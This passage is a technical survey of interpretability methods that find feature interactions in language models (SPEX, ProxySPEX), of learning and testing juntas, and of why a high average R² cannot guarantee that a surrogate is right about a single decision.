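Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A version of DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 film reviews, with words as features. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features. The same model answered 100 DROP questions, which require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, with words as features. The table gives the average R² for some of the length groups. The last column shows the best competing method that scores all sets up to a fixed size, where one was fast enough to run.

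| task | features | terms found | SPEX | best single-feature method | best method with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| film reviews | 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| film reviews | 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
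| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX was more faithful than the single-feature methods in every group, so interactions matter on these tasks. The evidence for sparsity is more mixed. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, about 100 terms explain three quarters of the variance, even though the function has at least 2²⁵⁶ coefficients. But on DROP, the terms SPEX found leave about half of the variance unexplained. That half may come from very many small coefficients or from larger ones that SPEX failed to decode, and we can't tell which from R² alone. SPEX also found fewer terms in longer reviews, but their spectra may not be simpler. Each word of a long review probably has a smaller effect, which is harder to detect above the noise.

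Random masks hide about half of the input, so Kang and colleagues also tested smaller changes. In their removal test, each method picks the few features whose removal should change the output most, and the test measures how much the output changes. On film reviews with 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as methods that score all pairs of features. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs of the same length, it did better than every other method. On longer inputs, it did better than the methods that score single features.

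HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated what share of the sentences in them had labels. SPEX had the highest share at every number of runs. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

The labels cannot show whether the model combined those sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability methods, objects that the labels form a flat set, whereas SPEX produces interactions between sentences. The score also counts a term as a perfect match whether it contains only one labelled sentence or combines all of them.

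### The trolley example

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might only strain the reader's muscles. When asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

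According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the mistake. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". This suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, tested the two explanations by rewording the question. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is stronger evidence than a high R², because the reworded questions contain no masks. However, the evidence comes from only one question, and they do not report replacing just "pulling" and "lever", which would show whether "trolley" was needed at all.

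The explanation also does not carry over to other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same question correctly only 11.8% of the time, and for this model SPEX found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet" in the sentence about stretching. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever.

### ProxySPEX and the spectrum of tree ensembles

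Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by fitting a model that is cheap to analyse. It works as follows:

1. Run the language model on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before.
3. Calculate the Fourier expansion of the trees exactly and keep the largest terms.
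4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, refit the coefficients of those terms to the model's outputs.

The third step uses a simple recursion. Suppose a tree splits on feature i, and its two branches compute f₊ when the feature is kept and f₋ when it is masked. The tree then computes

½(f₊ + f₋) + ½zᵢ(f₊ − f₋)

so its expansion follows from those of its branches. For the film review, a tree that first splits on "never" has the branches 1 + 2z₂ and −1 − 2z₂. Their average is 0 and half their difference is 1 + 2z₂, which gives z₁ + 2z₁z₂ as before.

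A tree of depth d has at most about 4^d terms, so T trees have at most about T·4^d. For 1,000 trees of depth 5, that is about a million. The features in each term must all lie on a single path through one of the trees, so trees of depth 5 cannot represent an interaction of more than five features. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full expansion.

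The ProxySPEX experiments used reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. The model for the photographs was CLIP. For HotpotQA, the main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced the results. For an input with n features, the number of model runs ranged from 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features.

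At equal R² on film reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX needed a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Fitting the trees also takes time, so total time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. Across the four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a regression that keeps only the most useful single-feature terms. It also beat LASSO in the removal test on all four datasets, while SPEX, with the same small number of runs, did so only on film reviews.

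### The hierarchy that the trees rely on

Boosted trees are good at finding an interaction if some of its features also matter on their own or in smaller groups. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, a tree can split on x₁ first because x₁ affects the average output. Once x₁ is fixed, x₁x₂ behaves like a single-feature term, so the tree can find x₂, and then x₃ in the same way. In a parity of five features, however, no feature changes the average output until the tree has split on the other four, and with 100 features it is unlikely to do that by chance. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random interactions of five features each and no smaller terms.

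The direct subset rate measures how far language models have the helpful structure. For each of the k largest terms, it takes the sets obtained by removing one feature and finds the share that are also among the k largest, then averages these shares over the k terms. The loan rule has a rate of 0 because its four largest terms include neither the constant nor any pair. On 20 samples from film reviews and captioned photographs, the rate was always above 80%.

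Single-feature terms inflate this rate, because each has a share of 1 whenever the constant is among the largest terms. If the constant and single features make up 80% of the terms, the rate is at least 80% regardless of the interactions. Butler and colleagues also report a more informative measure, the share of terms that can be built up one feature at a time with every intermediate set among the largest terms. This was close to 100%, so nearly all the large interactions did have subsets whose terms were also large.

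Both measures describe surrogates fitted by SPEX, which itself assumes sparsity, so the evidence is partly circular. However, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. By Parseval's identity, the squared errors in the surrogate's coefficients then sum to less than 10% of the variance, so its largest terms do belong to the model. The remaining variance could still contain many small interactions that follow no hierarchy. More importantly, they did not measure the hierarchy on DROP or HotpotQA, where SPEX had left much more of the variance unexplained. The evidence therefore covers a classifier and an image-matching model, but no model that generates text.

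### Interactions between attention heads and training images

The same method can explain parts of a model instead of parts of an input. Attention heads are the components that let a language model combine information from different words. Butler and colleagues switched off random selections of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three groups of three layers, each with 96 heads, and tested 5,000 selections per group. Each test took about 1.7 seconds, so each group took around two and a half hours.

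They then used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep, and tested the smaller models on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than both LASSO's and the best of 5,000 random selections, in all three groups and at every number of heads. With 111 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy is around four percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. In the first layers, the heads contributed almost independently. In later layers, interactions accounted for more of the weight, and these were mostly between heads in the same layer.

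In another study, Butler and colleagues treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as the features, and each run meant training an image classifier on half of them. They used results from 300,000 classifiers that other researchers had already trained. For 60 test images, ProxySPEX found groups of near-duplicate training images that added little to one another, and groups of different training images that helped more together than separately.

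### Evidence from other researchers

Other groups have since used SPEX and ProxySPEX or compared them with alternatives. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applied SPEX to a model that generates proteins, using 100,000 runs and allowing interactions of up to five features. Relatively few coefficients gave a high R², and most of the variance was in small sets. The experiment could not have found interactions among more than five features, but the high R² leaves little variance for them to explain.

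*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether the interactions are useful for building another model. It used SPEX to find interactions in large models for tabular data, then added the strongest to simple models that otherwise sum separate feature effects. On regression tasks with one added interaction, choosing it by its Fourier coefficient gave a better average rank (1.61) than FAST, an established selection method (3.56). With five interactions, both methods had an average rank of 5.00.

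Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, although both fit trees. This supports the use of trees but not the way ProxySPEX extracts terms from them. Thies and colleagues attribute part of ProxySPEX's error to discarding terms, which it must do because deep trees have so many. Better-tuned trees improved ProxySHAP on inputs with more than 1,000 features but did not improve ProxySPEX.

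The best evidence for sparsity comes from studies that ran a language model on every possible mask, because their results do not depend on an algorithm that assumes sparsity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced the model's outputs on all masks. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also found a few strong interactions and many negligible ones in eleven language models, including Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studied how fine-tuning changes interactions, also reports that they are highly sparse.

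These studies measure interactions that resemble ANDs, not parities, and an AND of many features has a huge number of Fourier coefficients. Their results therefore imply a sparse Fourier spectrum only if there are few strong interactions and each involves few features. For example, an AND of five features has 32 coefficients, so 30 such interactions produce at most 960. Running the model on every mask is possible only for inputs with at most a few dozen features, so these results provide little evidence about documents with hundreds of words.

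*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) found a different pattern in image classifiers. It switched the residual branches of two networks on and off in every combination and calculated all the Möbius coefficients. The sum of the squared coefficients was largest for sets of 5 of the 8 branches in ResNet-18 and 10 of the 16 in ResNet-34. This shows that interactions among a few branches do not always dominate, but it does not show that the Fourier spectra are concentrated on large sets. The formula for the Möbius coefficient of a set S contains a factor of 2^|S|. For a set of ten branches, this factor multiplies the square by about a million, so tiny Fourier coefficients on large sets can dominate the Möbius total.

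## Learning models that depend on only a few features

SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that a few combinations of features account for most of a model's output. A different assumption is that most features have no effect on the output. For example, a lender's form may have 100 questions, only ten of which affect the decision.

*Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) calls a feature relevant if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input, that is, if its influence is above 0. A k-junta is a function with at most k relevant features.

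A list of the relevant features is an attractive explanation because it holds for every input, not just on average. The other 90 answers never affect the model's output. An analyst who has the list can run the model on every combination of the ten relevant features' values and write down the complete rule in 1,024 rows. Any set that contains an irrelevant feature has a Fourier coefficient of 0, so at most 1,024 of the 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients are nonzero.

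*Testing Juntas Optimally with Samples* (Beretta, Harms and Koch, 2025) divides the task into three questions, illustrated with medical records: whether a disease depends on only k entries in a patient's record, which entries those are, and how the disease depends on them. A doctor has to answer from the patients who happen to come in, because nobody can make up a patient and see whether they have the disease. An auditor with query access to a lender's model can make up applicants and see how the model treats them, which makes the questions much easier to answer.

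### Friedgut's theorem

Low total influence is a sign that a model is close to a junta, a function that depends on only a few features. By Friedgut's theorem, if a yes/no decision has total influence K, then for every ε > 0 some function of at most 2^{O(K/ε)} features agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs. This bound does not depend on the total number of features, but it requires uniformly distributed inputs. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) gives a counterexample for inputs where each feature is rarely a "yes".

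The proof keeps every feature with influence of at least some small α and drops the rest. At most K/α features remain, because the influences add up to K. The error comes from two groups of sets:

- Sets of more than d features have total weight at most K/(d + 1), by the influence bound given earlier. Choosing d of about 2K/ε makes this at most ε/2.
- Sets of at most d features may contain a dropped feature i. The function D_i f is nonzero only where i is pivotal, which is rare. By the hypercontractive inequality, a function that is nonzero so rarely has little weight at low degree, in this case at most 3^d · Inf_i(f)^{3/2}. Over all dropped features this adds up to at most 3^d · √α · K.

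The second total is small only if α is exponentially small in d, which makes the number of remaining features exponential in K/ε.

*Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* gives an explicit bound of about K·e^{K/(2ε)} features, where ε is the mean squared error with outputs coded as 0 and 1. The table shows this bound for earlier examples with ε = 0.1, ignoring a small correction that would make the numbers larger.

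| rule | total influence | relevant features | Friedgut bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy one feature | 1 | 1 | 148 |
| loan rule | 1½ | 3 | 2,700 |
| selector with eight products | 2½ | 11 | 670,000 |
| more than half of 100 conditions | 8 | 100 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

For all four rules the bound is far larger than the true number, and it is never useful here for a model with 100 features. However, any such bound must grow exponentially in K. For example, a selector with 20 address bits has total influence 11 and more than a million data bits. A junta that omits a data bit is right only half the time when the address selects that bit. To be right on 90% of inputs, it must therefore include at least 80% of the data bits, or about 839,000 features.

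The bound on junta size is smaller for credit scorecards and other rules that compare a weighted sum with a cutoff. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) proves that every such rule is close to a junta whose size is K² times a polynomial in 1/ε.

### Finding the features from random examples

Suppose an auditor knows that a model with 100 features is a 10-junta, meaning it depends on at most 10 of them, and has a log of its decisions on random applicants. Beretta and colleagues note that learning a rule that depends on at most k of n features, with an error of at most ε, takes on the order of (2^k + log C(n,k))/ε entries, where C(n,k) is the number of sets of k features. Under a general bound that Servedio presents, about 7,400 entries are enough for the auditor to reach an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 features, about 7,700 are enough.

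Naming the features takes fewer examples than learning the rule. A set of k features is ruled out as soon as two examples agree on all of them but have different outputs. Such pairs appear long before the log contains every combination of the k features, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Beretta and colleagues prove that the number of examples is of order

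(√(2^k log C(n,k)) + log C(n,k))/ε

Ignoring constant factors, this is about a quarter of the number of examples needed to learn the rule when k = 10, and less than a hundredth when k = 20. Testing whether a model is a k-junta provably takes as many examples as identifying its features.

The obstacle to learning a model that depends on only a few features is computing time. The obvious method checks every set of ten features against the log of the model's decisions. With 100 features, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such sets, and checking them at a million per second takes about 200 days. With 1,000 features, there are 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and checking them takes about 8 billion years. Every known algorithm that learns all k-juntas (functions that depend on at most k of the n features) from random examples takes time that grows as n^{Θ(k)}.

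### Binary search with queries

An auditor who can run the model avoids this search. Mossel and colleagues describe how, and credit the idea to Avrim Blum and Pat Langley. The auditor starts with two inputs that produce different outputs and changes one into the other, one feature at a time. The output must change at some step, and the feature changed at that step is relevant. Binary search finds such a step without running the model on every input along the way.

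Suppose a form has eight questions and the lender applies the loan rule to questions 2, 5 and 7, so approval requires a "yes" to at least two of them. The auditor doesn't know this, but has seen that answering "yes" to all eight questions leads to approval and answering "no" to all eight leads to refusal.

| answers to questions 1–8 | output | conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + + + + + | approve | |
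| − − − − − − − − | refuse | a relevant feature is among 1–8 |
| − − − − + + + + | approve | a relevant feature is among 5–8 |
| − − − − − − + + | refuse | a relevant feature is 5 or 6 |
| − − − − − + + + | refuse | feature 5 is relevant |

The last row differs from the third only in question 5, and the output changes. The auditor then holds question 5 at "no" and looks for two inputs that still have different outputs. With "yes" everywhere else the lender approves, and with "no" everywhere else it refuses. A second binary search finds question 2, and it takes only two more runs because one of the inputs it needs is already in the table. The auditor finds question 7 in the same way, by holding question 2 at "yes" and question 5 at "no".

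The three searches take 12 runs, including the starting inputs. Two more runs complete the eight-row table for questions 2, 5 and 7. If the auditor knows that the model is a 3-junta, these 14 runs determine the output on all 256 inputs. Otherwise, a fourth question could matter in a combination of answers that the auditor has not tried.

In general, the slow step is finding two inputs with different outputs. An auditor can draw a random input, make a copy that keeps the relevant features found so far and randomises the others, and compare the two outputs. If a k-junta has a relevant feature that the auditor has not found, the outputs differ with probability at least 2^{−k}, or one in 1,024 for ten features. Each binary search then takes at most seven runs. With 95% confidence, finding all ten features and filling in the table takes at most about 110,000 runs and almost no other computation.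 Servedio gives the general running time as polynomial in n and 2^k.

An auditor who can query the model may therefore need more runs than the log has entries, but avoids the 200 days of computing. A rule that approves only applicants who meet ten conditions is close to the worst case for this search, because random applicants almost never get approved. With a parity of ten features, two random inputs have different outputs half the time, so the search takes only about 100 runs.

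### Why parities are hard to find from averages

The same parity is the hardest case for an auditor who has only random examples and looks for correlations. The parity of any smaller set of these features, even nine of the ten, is uncorrelated with the output, so the auditor can't tell when a guess is nearly right. Neither the auditor nor the boosted trees in ProxySPEX can build up the set one feature at a time.

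The statistical query model makes this precise. In this model, the analyst never sees individual examples. Instead, the analyst names any property of an input and its output, and receives the average of that property to within a tolerance τ. Nearly all standard learning algorithms can work in this way, including the low-degree algorithm. Mossel and colleagues apply a bound by Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman, by which an analyst who makes q such queries can learn all k-juntas only if

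q/τ² ≥ C(n,k)

The bound follows from Parseval's identity, which implies that no property can have a correlation above τ with more than 1/τ² parities. For every other parity, the answer to the query can be the same as if the outputs were random. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates out of C(n,k). If the parity depends on ten of 100 features and the averages are accurate to within 0.01, the analyst needs at least 1.7 billion queries.

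An exact parity is still easy to learn by other means. If "yes" is coded as 0 and "no" as 1, the parity becomes a sum modulo 2, and each example gives a linear equation about which features the parity uses. As Servedio notes, Gaussian elimination solves these equations in polynomial time. With 100 features, 110 random examples are enough to identify the ones the parity uses with probability above 99.9%.

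This shortcut fails when the outputs only roughly follow a parity. If a quarter of them differ from it, the chance that 100 equations are all true is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Servedio reports that the fastest known algorithm for noisy parities on n features takes time 2^{O(n/log n)}, and that most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. When the parity has only k features, checking every set of k features still works, in about n^k time. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, note that if noisy sparse parities are as hard to learn as researchers suspect, no method using random examples can do much better than n^{Ω(k)}.

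### Faster than checking every set

For uniformly distributed inputs, Mossel and colleagues found the first large improvement over checking every set of features. Their algorithm uses correlations and linear algebra to find one relevant feature, then splits the examples by that feature's value and repeats the search in each group.

The first part of the algorithm estimates the coefficient of every set of up to t features and rounds each estimate to the exact value, as for low-degree decisions. Any set with a nonzero coefficient contains only relevant features.

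The second part writes the output as a polynomial modulo 2, in which multiplication is AND and addition is parity. If the polynomial has degree d, Gaussian elimination can solve for the coefficients of the roughly n^d products of up to d features. The parity of ten features has degree 1 modulo 2, even though its Fourier degree is 10. An AND of ten features has degree 10 modulo 2, but each of those features is individually correlated with the output.

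Mossel and colleagues prove that one of the two parts always succeeds. Suppose a junta with k relevant features outputs "yes" on exactly half of its inputs and is neither the parity of all k features nor the negation of that parity. Suppose also that its coefficients are zero on every set of fewer than t features. Multiplying the junta by the parity of all k features replaces each set in its expansion with that set's complement, so the product has degree at most k − t. Undoing the multiplication only adds a sum of single features modulo 2, so the junta also has degree at most k − t as a polynomial modulo 2. If the junta does not output "yes" on exactly half of its inputs, it has a nonzero coefficient on some non-empty set of at most 2k/3 features.

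The two parts balance best when t is about 0.704k, which gives a running time of roughly n^{0.704k}. Gregory Valiant later reduced it to about n^{0.6k}. If a model depends on ten of 1,000 features, these figures are about 10²¹ and 10¹⁸, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten features. Both figures leave out factors that depend on 2^k. For ten of 100 features, the first figure is larger than the number of sets and the second is only 17 times smaller, so neither algorithm helps much in practice.

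Many juntas are much easier to learn than the worst case. In a monotone junta, each relevant feature has a single-feature coefficient equal to its influence, which is at least 2^{1−k}. Estimating n coefficients is then enough to find all the relevant features, in time polynomial in n and 2^k. Mossel and colleagues also show that the same method works for almost every k-junta whose table of outputs is random. All the single-feature coefficients are nonzero in at least 75% of such tables for k = 10, and in at least 98% for k = 20. Small random changes to the features' probabilities also make juntas easy to learn, so Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, call the difficulty under uniform inputs "extremely brittle".

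### Hardness from cryptography

The bound for statistical queries does not rule out an algorithm that learns juntas quickly from individual examples. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives strong evidence that no such algorithm exists if the inputs may follow any distribution. The evidence depends on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations that share a secret solution from random ones. Much of modern cryptography also depends on LWE being hard.

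Vardi makes either of two assumptions about how hard it is. The weaker one is that for some fixed β between ½ and 1, no algorithm solves LWE with n unknowns in time 2^{O(n^β)}. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on N features once the number of relevant features is of order

(log N)^{1/β − 1} (log log N)²

For every allowed β, the number of relevant features grows more slowly than log N, so a table of outputs for such a junta has far fewer than N rows. The only hard part is therefore finding the right features. Under the stronger assumption that LWE takes exponential time, any number of relevant features that grows faster than log log N · log log log N is enough.

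The proof turns an encryption scheme into a learning problem. Anyone can encrypt random bits with the public key to produce unlimited examples, each pairing an encrypted message with the bit inside it. Decryption normally uses most of the encrypted message, so Vardi adds tables to the message that list what each possible value of each small block of the secret key would contribute to decryption. The true key determines which entry of each table is needed. The hidden bit is then a junta of the enlarged message, and the positions of its relevant features encode the secret key. A fast learning algorithm could predict the bits in new messages and so break the encryption.

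The result applies even to algorithms that only predict the outputs without identifying the relevant features, and even if their predictions are only slightly better than guessing. Under the stronger assumption, no algorithm can learn juntas with log N relevant features in time N^{o(log N/(log log N)²)}. This lower bound is close to the N^{O(log N)} time it takes to check every set of log N features. The same bounds hold for decision trees with as many leaves as the junta's truth table has rows. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson proved an earlier hardness result in 2010 for juntas with about log N relevant features, but under less widely studied assumptions.

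Vardi's result does not cover uniformly random inputs, which Vardi lists as an open question. The encrypted messages with their tables are very far from uniform. The result also does not limit an auditor who can query the model, since such an auditor can learn the same juntas by binary search in polynomial time. The result concerns growth as N increases and gives no running time for learning a model that depends on ten of 100 features. With β = ⅔ and no constant factor, the expression above falls below log N only when N exceeds 2^65,536.

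### Models that are only nearly juntas

Trained models seldom ignore a feature completely. Suppose a model with 100 features follows a rule that uses only ten of them on 99% of inputs, but its output depends on all 100 on the other 1%. Binary search, repeated long enough, would find all 100 features, which would be correct but useless as an explanation.

Ordinary junta testing does not help with such a model either. A junta tester accepts every k-junta and rejects every function that differs from all k-juntas on at least a fraction ε of inputs, but it may accept or reject any function in between. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) describes a tester by Eric Blais that meets this standard with only O(k log k + k/ε) runs, regardless of the number of features.

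A tolerant tester must accept any function within ε₁ of some k-junta, not just exact k-juntas, and reject any function at least ε₂ away from all of them. The spectrum gives bounds on this distance. For a set T of features, let W be the sum of the squared coefficients on all sets that are not contained in T. The best rule that uses only the features in T is wrong on a fraction of inputs between W/4 and W. In the loan rule, if T consists of steady income and repayment record, the terms −½x₁x₂x₃ and ½x₃ fall outside T and W is ½. The best rule on these two features is wrong for a quarter of applicants, because the two answers differ for half of applicants and the rule is wrong for half of those.

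Finding a good k-feature explanation therefore means finding k features whose subsets carry most of the Fourier weight, which is much harder than finding features that have any influence at all. The best known tolerant tester, from Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, needs 2^{Õ(k^{1/3})} runs for a fixed gap between ε₁ and ε₂ (the tilde hides logarithmic factors). It chooses each input based on earlier outputs. Testers that choose all their inputs in advance, as SPEX does with its masks, need about 2^{√k} runs.

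Chen and colleagues build their tester on a new algorithm for agnostically learning conjunctions (ANDs). An agnostic learner of conjunctions tries to predict almost as well as the best conjunction, without assuming that any conjunction fits the data exactly. The new algorithm works under any input distribution and runs in time 2^{Õ(n^{1/3})}, whereas the exponent in earlier algorithms was about √n. Both the testing and learning problems involve looking for a simple rule that fits most of the data, and in both the exponent fell from a square root to a cube root.

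Nobody knows how far this can improve. In *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (2023), Xi Chen and Shyamal Patel proved that tolerant testing sometimes needs more than polynomially many runs, while ordinary testing never does. Their bound, k^{Ω(log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁)))}, exceeds every polynomial only when ε₁ and ε₂ are very close together. Tal and Yuan point out that no such lower bound is known even for ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.49. They do prove one for features that explain the output only weakly. Deciding whether some set of k features has a correlation of at least 1/k with the output, or no set has one above 1/(2k²), takes k^{Ω(log k)} runs.

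Tolerant testing is even harder with random examples. Beretta and colleagues prove that for some choices of ε₁ and ε₂, a tolerant tester needs nearly 2^k examples when inputs are uniform, about as many as it takes to learn the whole rule.

### Checking the assumption about inputs

An agnostic learner that uses queries usually guarantees a near-best surrogate only for one input distribution, such as the uniform one. If real applicants are distributed differently, the surrogate may be poor for them. A safer method, which learning theorists call testable learning, would take a sample of real applicants and either return a surrogate that is near-best for them or report that they don't follow the assumed distribution. It could report this only if it were true.

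Lange and Qiao prove that queries do not make testable learning much faster than ordinary agnostic learning from random examples. For instance, if noisy sparse parities are hard to learn, no testable agnostic learner for k-juntas runs in time n^{o(k)} under uniform inputs, even if it can query the model.

The proof shows how to use a testable learner without a model to query. Suppose an analyst has a set of uniformly random inputs with yes/no labels and wants to know whether the labels follow some junta or are noise. The analyst picks a random function, answers all the learner's queries with it, and gives the learner only the examples whose labels agree with it. If the labels are noise, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner must return a surrogate, which will be right on only about half of fresh examples. If the labels follow a junta, that junta fits all the remaining examples,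 so the learner must either find an accurate surrogate or reject the inputs as non-uniform. A rejection or an accurate surrogate therefore indicates a junta, and an earlier theorem turns any method that can distinguish juntas from noise into an agnostic learner that needs no queries.

Lange and Qiao show, without any unproven assumption, that no method that uses queries only to estimate averages can be an efficient testable learner for k-juntas when k grows with n. This follows from the statistical query bound and applies to methods that estimate influences.

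These limits apply to models that are only nearly juntas. If the model is exactly a k-junta, binary search recovers its whole rule, and the recovered rule matches the model's decision for every applicant, whatever distribution the applicants come from.

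## Average accuracy and the explanation of a single decision

For models that are not exactly juntas, most methods only aim for a small average error. People nevertheless use the resulting surrogates to explain single decisions, usually on the following argument:

1. The surrogate has a high R² over random masks of this input.
2. The surrogate therefore matches the model.
3. The terms of the surrogate therefore explain this decision.

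The second statement does not follow from the first, because R² is an average over all masks, while the model made its decision on the complete input, which corresponds to only one mask.

A high R² limits how often the surrogate can be badly wrong. If we measure errors in standard deviations of the model's output, the average squared error is 1 − R². The error can therefore exceed t on at most a fraction (1 − R²)/t² of masks. With an R² of 0.99, it exceeds half a standard deviation on at most 4% of masks, but the complete input may be in that 4%.

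### How far the full text is from the random masks

Kang et al. and Butler et al. measure R² on masks that keep each feature with probability ½. For a 256-word text, these masks keep 128 words on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The text the model classified has all 256 words, 16 standard deviations above the average. Even the fullest of 10,000 random masks usually keeps only about 159 words. R² therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's output when roughly half the words are missing.

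Small errors that mostly cancel on those masks can add up on the full text. Suppose a surrogate omits a small positive effect c of each of the 256 words but is otherwise correct, so its error is c(z₁ + … + z₂₅₆). The root-mean-square error over random masks is 16c, but on the full text all the terms have the same sign and the error is 256c, which is 16 times as large.

For example, SPEX had an average R² of 0.76 on reviews of 256 to 511 words, or a root-mean-square error of 0.49 standard deviations. If omitted effects of this kind caused all of that error, the surrogate would be wrong by about 7.8 standard deviations on a full 256-word review. Each omitted coefficient would be 0.03 standard deviations, too small for SPEX to detect reliably.

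Omitted interactions can make this worse. On the full text, an error made up of N parity terms can reach √N times its root-mean-square size, as it does when all N coefficients are equal. A 256-word text has about 9 billion sets of up to five words, so the factor could be as high as 95,000.

These are worst cases, and the removal tests described earlier give some evidence that real surrogates do better, since the tests start from the full input and SPEX did well in them. However, the tests don't compare the change in the model's output with the change the surrogate predicted. A surrogate that predicted every change to be twice its true size would select the same features and get the same score.

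### A rare trigger

A surrogate can have an almost perfect R² and still be wrong about the input it is supposed to explain. Suppose a text contains a 20-word quotation, and a model recognises the quotation only if it is complete. Its value function is

f(z) = z₁ + 2·AND(z₂, …, z₂₁)

where z₁ stands for a word elsewhere in the text, and the AND equals 1 if all 20 words of the quotation are kept and 0 otherwise. The other words have no effect.

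The surrogate z₁ is correct unless a mask keeps the whole quotation, which happens for one mask in 1,048,576. Its mean squared error is 4/2²⁰, so its R² is about 0.999996. If an analyst tests it on 10,000 random masks, there is a 99% chance that none keeps the whole quotation and the measured R² is exactly 1. But on the full text, the model returns 3 and the surrogate returns 1.

The missing term is hard to see in the spectrum because it consists of 2²⁰ parity terms, each with a coefficient of 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.000002. A search for large coefficients would return only z₁. The parity terms are all positive and add up to 2 when every word of the quotation is present, but they cancel exactly if any word is missing.

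On the full text, masking any one of the 21 words lowers the score from 3 to 1. The surrogate's explanation therefore includes one of these words and omits 20 others that matter just as much for this decision. An analyst could find all 21 by masking each word in turn, which takes 257 runs for a 256-word text.

Shapley values also show that something is missing. They must add up to 4, the full text's score (3) minus the fully masked text's score (−1). The word outside the quotation gets 2, and each word of the quotation gets 0.1. This is the reverse of the film review, where SHAP's surrogate was exact on the full sentence but had a negative R².

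### Exceptions at unknown inputs

The quotation is easy to detect because the analyst starts from a text that contains it. If a model behaves unusually on a single unknown input, no method can find that input efficiently.

Suppose an analyst knows that a model follows a rule g, except possibly at one unknown input a. The analyst wants to determine whether there is an exception, with a probability of error of at most δ. Models with and without the exception give the same outputs until the analyst tries a. The analyst must therefore try a with probability at least 1 − 2δ, even when the model has no exception. This is true for every possible a, so adding up these probabilities over all 2ⁿ inputs shows that the analyst must try at least (1 − 2δ)2ⁿ inputs on average.

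With 100 features and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.1 × 10³⁰ runs. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs does not help. Neither does R², since changing one decision in a balanced yes/no rule lowers the R² of g by only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

An exception takes fewer trials to find if it depends on fewer features. If an unusual output requires a particular combination of values of k known features, then by the same argument the analyst must try about 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a million for 20 features and a trillion for 40.

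### The cost of accuracy at every input

A model of low degree cannot have isolated exceptions of this kind. If a model and a surrogate both have degree at most d and differ at all, they differ on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of inputs. An analyst who can assume low degree or exact sparsity can therefore guarantee a small error at every input without running the model on all of them.

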